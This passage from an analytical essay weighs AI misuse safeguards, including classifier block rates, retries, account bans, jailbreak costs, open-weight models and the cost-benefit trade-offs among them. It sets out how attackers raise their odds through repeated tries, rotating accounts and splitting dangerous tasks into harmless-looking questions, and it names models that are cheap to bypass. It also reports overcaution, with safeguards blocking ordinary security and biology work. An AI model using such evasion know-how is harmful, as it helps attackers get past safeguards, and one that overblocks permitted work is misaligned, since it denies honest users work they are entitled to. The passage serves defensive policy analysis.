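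The last three safeguards in the table act after the model has answered. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the buyer used a bypassed chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. If an attack needs the DNA, and screening halves the chance of getting it, the chance of the attack also halves. But if nine suppliers in ten screen their orders and an attacker can find the tenth, screening could reduce the chance of an attack by much less than 90%.

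Patching works on the same principle. In the earlier example, 8,100 of 10,000 companies were exposed to an attacker who needed two days to write an exploit, because only 10% of the exposed companies installed the patch each day. At 20% a day, 6,400 would be exposed. Moderation comes last. It can keep people from reading a false article, but somebody may already have seen a fake nude by the time a platform removes it.

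### What a 99% block rate means

Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests. If fraudsters ask for a million scam messages, about 10,000 get through, and harm proportional to the number of messages falls by about 99%. But an attacker who needs only one answer and can make 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of getting it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Share of tries blocked | Reduction in harm that scales with volume | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
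|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1% |

A developer that goes from blocking 90% of requests for help with fraud to blocking 99% prevents nine-tenths of the remaining fraud, but a determined attacker who keeps trying still has a better than even chance of succeeding.

The middle column assumes that fraudsters don't send more requests to make up for the blocked ones. If each request costs one cent, a 99% block rate raises the price of a message that gets through to $1. A fraudster who makes an average of $50 from each person they approach will pay that, but one who makes 50 cents will stop. The classifier therefore protects people best against indiscriminate scams that earn little per person.

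The last column assumes that tries are independent and that one answer is enough. Sending the same request 100 times achieves little if the classifier gives the same result each time. A project that needs 20 separate answers, each with a 1% chance of getting through, would take about 2,000 tries on average. A universal bypass removes most of that protection, because a bypass that unlocks one answer will probably unlock the other 19.

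It can be hard to tell from published results whether a safeguard limits volume or denies capability. In tests that Anthropic reports, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan tried to get information from Fable 5.1 on 200 subjects, half of them harmful and half dual-use. It got something useful on two, both dual-use. That is a 99% block rate per subject, but the attacker may have made many attempts on each subject, in which case the block rate per attempt was higher. The absence of successes on the 100 harmful subjects is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

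When nearly all responses are already harmless, a small improvement can remove most of the harmful ones that remain. Without its classifiers or any added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of clearly harmful requests. With the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, the figure was 99.5%. The share of harmful answers therefore fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, a drop of roughly nine-tenths.

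### How detection changes the odds

An attacker who makes 100 tries also gives the developer up to 100 chances to notice. Suppose the developer closes the account after one blocked request in ten, on average, and the attacker can't come back. Each try has a 1% chance of success and a 9.9% chance of ending in a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%

instead of 63%. If the attacker can use ten accounts one after another, the chance goes back up to about 62%. Bans therefore depend heavily on how hard it is to open a new account.

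Account bans also raise a fraudster's costs. On average, 100 requests produce about ten bans and one message that gets through. If a replacement account costs $1, the bans raise the cost of each successful message from $1 to about $11.

Developers can't ban people every time a classifier fires, because honest users trigger classifiers too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A user with 100 sessions a year might trigger them five times. If each flag carried a one-in-ten chance of a ban, that user would have a 41% chance of losing the account that year.

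Attackers are also rare. If 100 of ten million accounts belong to attackers, a monitor that flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 honest users. If the developer waits for three independent flags before acting, it will catch 97 attackers and only about ten honest users. Real flags are not independent, since a virologist's ordinary work will set off the same alarm repeatedly, but the example shows why evidence from a whole account is much more useful than evidence from a single request.

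Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well filters that check each request separately work when people split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. Asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of 50 harmful multiple-choice questions in biology. When attackers split up the questions and used a weaker model to combine the answers, they got about half of the 50 right. Brown and colleagues propose "stateful" defences, which keep a record of each user's requests and block the user once the record contains enough evidence of misuse. They acknowledge that an attacker may try to avoid being blocked by changing accounts.

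Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. The company thinks preventing every universal bypass is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can catch them before attackers use them widely. That is a good standard for fraud and most cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring where one use is enough to cause the harm. Biological projects take a long time, though, and someone who needs advice for eight weeks gives the developer many more chances to notice than someone who needs a single answer.

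Whether users can see a safeguard also matters. Anthropic hid some of Fable 5's safeguards at first, though not those for cyber and biology. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic then apologised, called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Honest users can now see why they got a worse answer, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts can also see which ones failed.

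### What finding a bypass costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the strength of each model's safeguards by how much it cost to bypass them. Its tests found universal bypasses of Grok 4.5 for $58 and of Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that an attacker who wanted help only with cyberattacks could bypass Grok for $24. The tests found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000.

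These prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal bypasses by about ten. FAR.AI says the dollar figures measure how hard a bypass is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

An attacker pays to find a bypass only once, so the cost per use depends on how long the bypass lasts. A bypass that costs $14,000 to find adds 1.4 cents to the cost of each message if it is used for a million scam messages. If the developer notices and fixes it after 10,000 messages, it adds $1.40 to each, and the fraudster has to pay for another search. AI Frontiers reports that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know about it. Monitoring and quick repairs can therefore make a strong classifier useful against volume as well as capability.

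A quick repair may come too late to stop a group that needs only one answer. A price of $14,000 would stop most lone novices, but it is small next to the cost of equipping a laboratory and negligible for a state. Searching for a bypass may also expose the group. In another test of Fable 5.1, the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal bypass. An attacker who did the same would probably lose many accounts.

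The difference between $58 and $14,000 seems to come mostly from how much developers invest in safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that models' scores on capability benchmarks explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted bypasses (*R*² = 0.097). A developer can't expect its next model to be harder to bypass just because it is more capable. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with a known defence, and wants all developers to meet a minimum standard based on defences their competitors already use.

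### What safeguards cost honest users

Fable 5's classifiers block a much larger band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, than any earlier Claude model's. The larger margin catches more disguised attacks, and it also means that a minor bypass may reach only the probably harmless material within it.

Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, but that average doesn't show which users were affected. If biologists and security professionals accounted for 4% of sessions, the safeguards could have interrupted all of their sessions and the overall rate could still have been below 5%. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code triggered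 the safeguards.

Safeguards also gave other users worse results. According to paddo, people complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until an outside tester found that the model hadn't changed and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 beside those for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

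In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, which removed much of this burden. It rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. Anthropic found that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for how many such requests get through, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety. If it didn't, roughly six in seven of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic defends the original filter on the grounds that a more precise one wasn't ready, and waiting for it would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

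Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards in September. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most people receive software, because attackers are less likely to have the source code. Since the rule is based on who is likely to be asking, it will sometimes block a legitimate researcher examining a program whose maker won't share its code. Anthropic expects significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than with Opus 5, because the new model is better at hacking and its safeguards therefore have a wider safety margin.

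For professional work in both fields, Anthropic now relies more on vetting. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says that Fable keeps its strong safeguards, while organisations can apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes. These programmes should help hospitals and security companies, but may do less for students and unpaid maintainers of free software, who have no organisation to apply through.

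### How other models limit the benefit

A safeguard on one model can deny an attacker only the capabilities they can't get from another. FAR.AI argues that attackers will try several models, so security depends on the least protected model they can reach. If Grok 4.5 can do a task and its safeguards cost $58 to bypass, spending millions on Fable 5's safeguards does little to stop that task. Fable 5's safeguards still restrict access to capabilities that Grok 4.5 lacks.

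Raising every hosted model to the same standard would help until an open-weight model catches up. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, describes the safeguards on open-weight models as brittle and easy to bypass. Bans and a 30-day record also don't work on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

Brown and colleagues found that web searches and uncensored open-weight models were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. To measure what a strong model adds, they needed questions that weak models got wrong and well-protected models refused to answer. Of the 4,800 candidates they generated, only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed all their filters. A developer that blocks 99% of the requests in an ordinary test may therefore be blocking mostly help that an attacker could get elsewhere.

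### The case for spending on capability

Anthropic has made the clearest case for putting capability first. It blocked nearly all biology at Fable 5's launch because misuse could be catastrophic, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Its cyber rules follow the same reasoning and prohibit requests that would help attackers far more than defenders, such as help with ransomware. Anthropic also aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.

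A state weapons programme is the attacker least likely to be stopped by a price of $14,000, and it can also hire experts and run the largest open-weight models. Classifiers may do more against small groups with some training and little money. But the filter also slows down people working on vaccines and treatments, who would be needed if an attack succeeded.

### The case for spending on volume

Volume uplift is already causing harm that people can count. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described this autumn's cyberattacks as an old kind of misuse that AI had made faster or easier, and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate described the Grok images in a similar way. A developer that spends money on monitoring can see within months whether losses or complaints fall, and can spend the money elsewhere if they don't.

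However, professional fraudsters can switch to an open-weight model more easily than almost anyone, and banks and email providers already have reasons to stop them. The harm people can count may also be the smaller part of the total. A pandemic that cost $1tn would do as much financial damage as nearly 48 years of fraud losses at the level Americans reported to the FBI in 2025.

### The case for comparing expected harm

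Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, and later Anterola and colleagues, propose measuring both kinds of harm on one scale. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. Monitoring would prevent 60% of $20m in yearly fraud. A classifier would cut by 90% the small yearly chance that somebody uses the model to cause a $1tn pandemic.

| Measure | Expected yearly harm without it | Yearly saving |
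|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for fraud | $20m | $12m |
| Classifier, if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 | $100m | $90m |
| Classifier, if the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 | $10m | $9m |

The classifier is a better choice than monitoring only if the chance is above about 1 in 75,000. Nobody knows the chance that precisely. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. Only part of that risk would come from any one model.

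Anterola and colleagues ran into the same problem. They could calculate a rough figure for cybercrime, but judged the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold. They still think the method is useful for biology because it identifies which evidence is missing. A critic could reply that developers have to set their budgets before that evidence arrives, and that a method that can't rank the two measures doesn't help them choose.

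To remove 90% of the risk in the example from an attacker who can make 100 independent tries, a classifier would have to block about 99.9% of requests, not 90%. If its false alarms also stopped $20m worth of honest research a year, its net benefit would be $70m at the higher chance, but at the lower chance it would do $11m more harm than good. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared halfway through the year, the $90m saving would shrink to about $45m.

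### The case for downstream defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harm depends on how somebody uses the email. An email provider can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where the link leads. Such defences also work against attackers who use open-weight models or no AI at all.

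Anthropic accepts part of this argument, writing that legitimate and criminal hacking differ in who does the work and with what authorisation. But it blocks the riskiest requests until it can identify trustworthy users, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target.

The argument is strongest for phishing and ordinary intrusions, where filters and repairs already exist and people can usually recover from a failure. It is weaker for fake nudes. The most reliable way to protect the victim is to stop the tool from making the picture, since moderators may take days to remove it and can't reach copies on people's phones. The argument is also weaker for pandemics, because DNA screening covers only some of the steps needed to cause one, and vaccines and hospitals act once people are already ill.

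Developers also don't control most downstream defences. Anthropic can retrain a classifier in a few weeks, but it can't make every DNA supplier screen its orders or every hospital update its computers. It could help pay for such work, as it did when it gave companies credits to search their own software for flaws, but governments and industries would have to do most of it.

The value of each defence depends on the others. Suppose the expected harm from a pandemic is $100m a year, and that a classifier and DNA screening would each remove 90% of it, independently. Whichever is added first saves $90m a year, and the second saves only $9m more. If attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model, the classifier saves nothing, so screening saves the full $90m even if it is added second.
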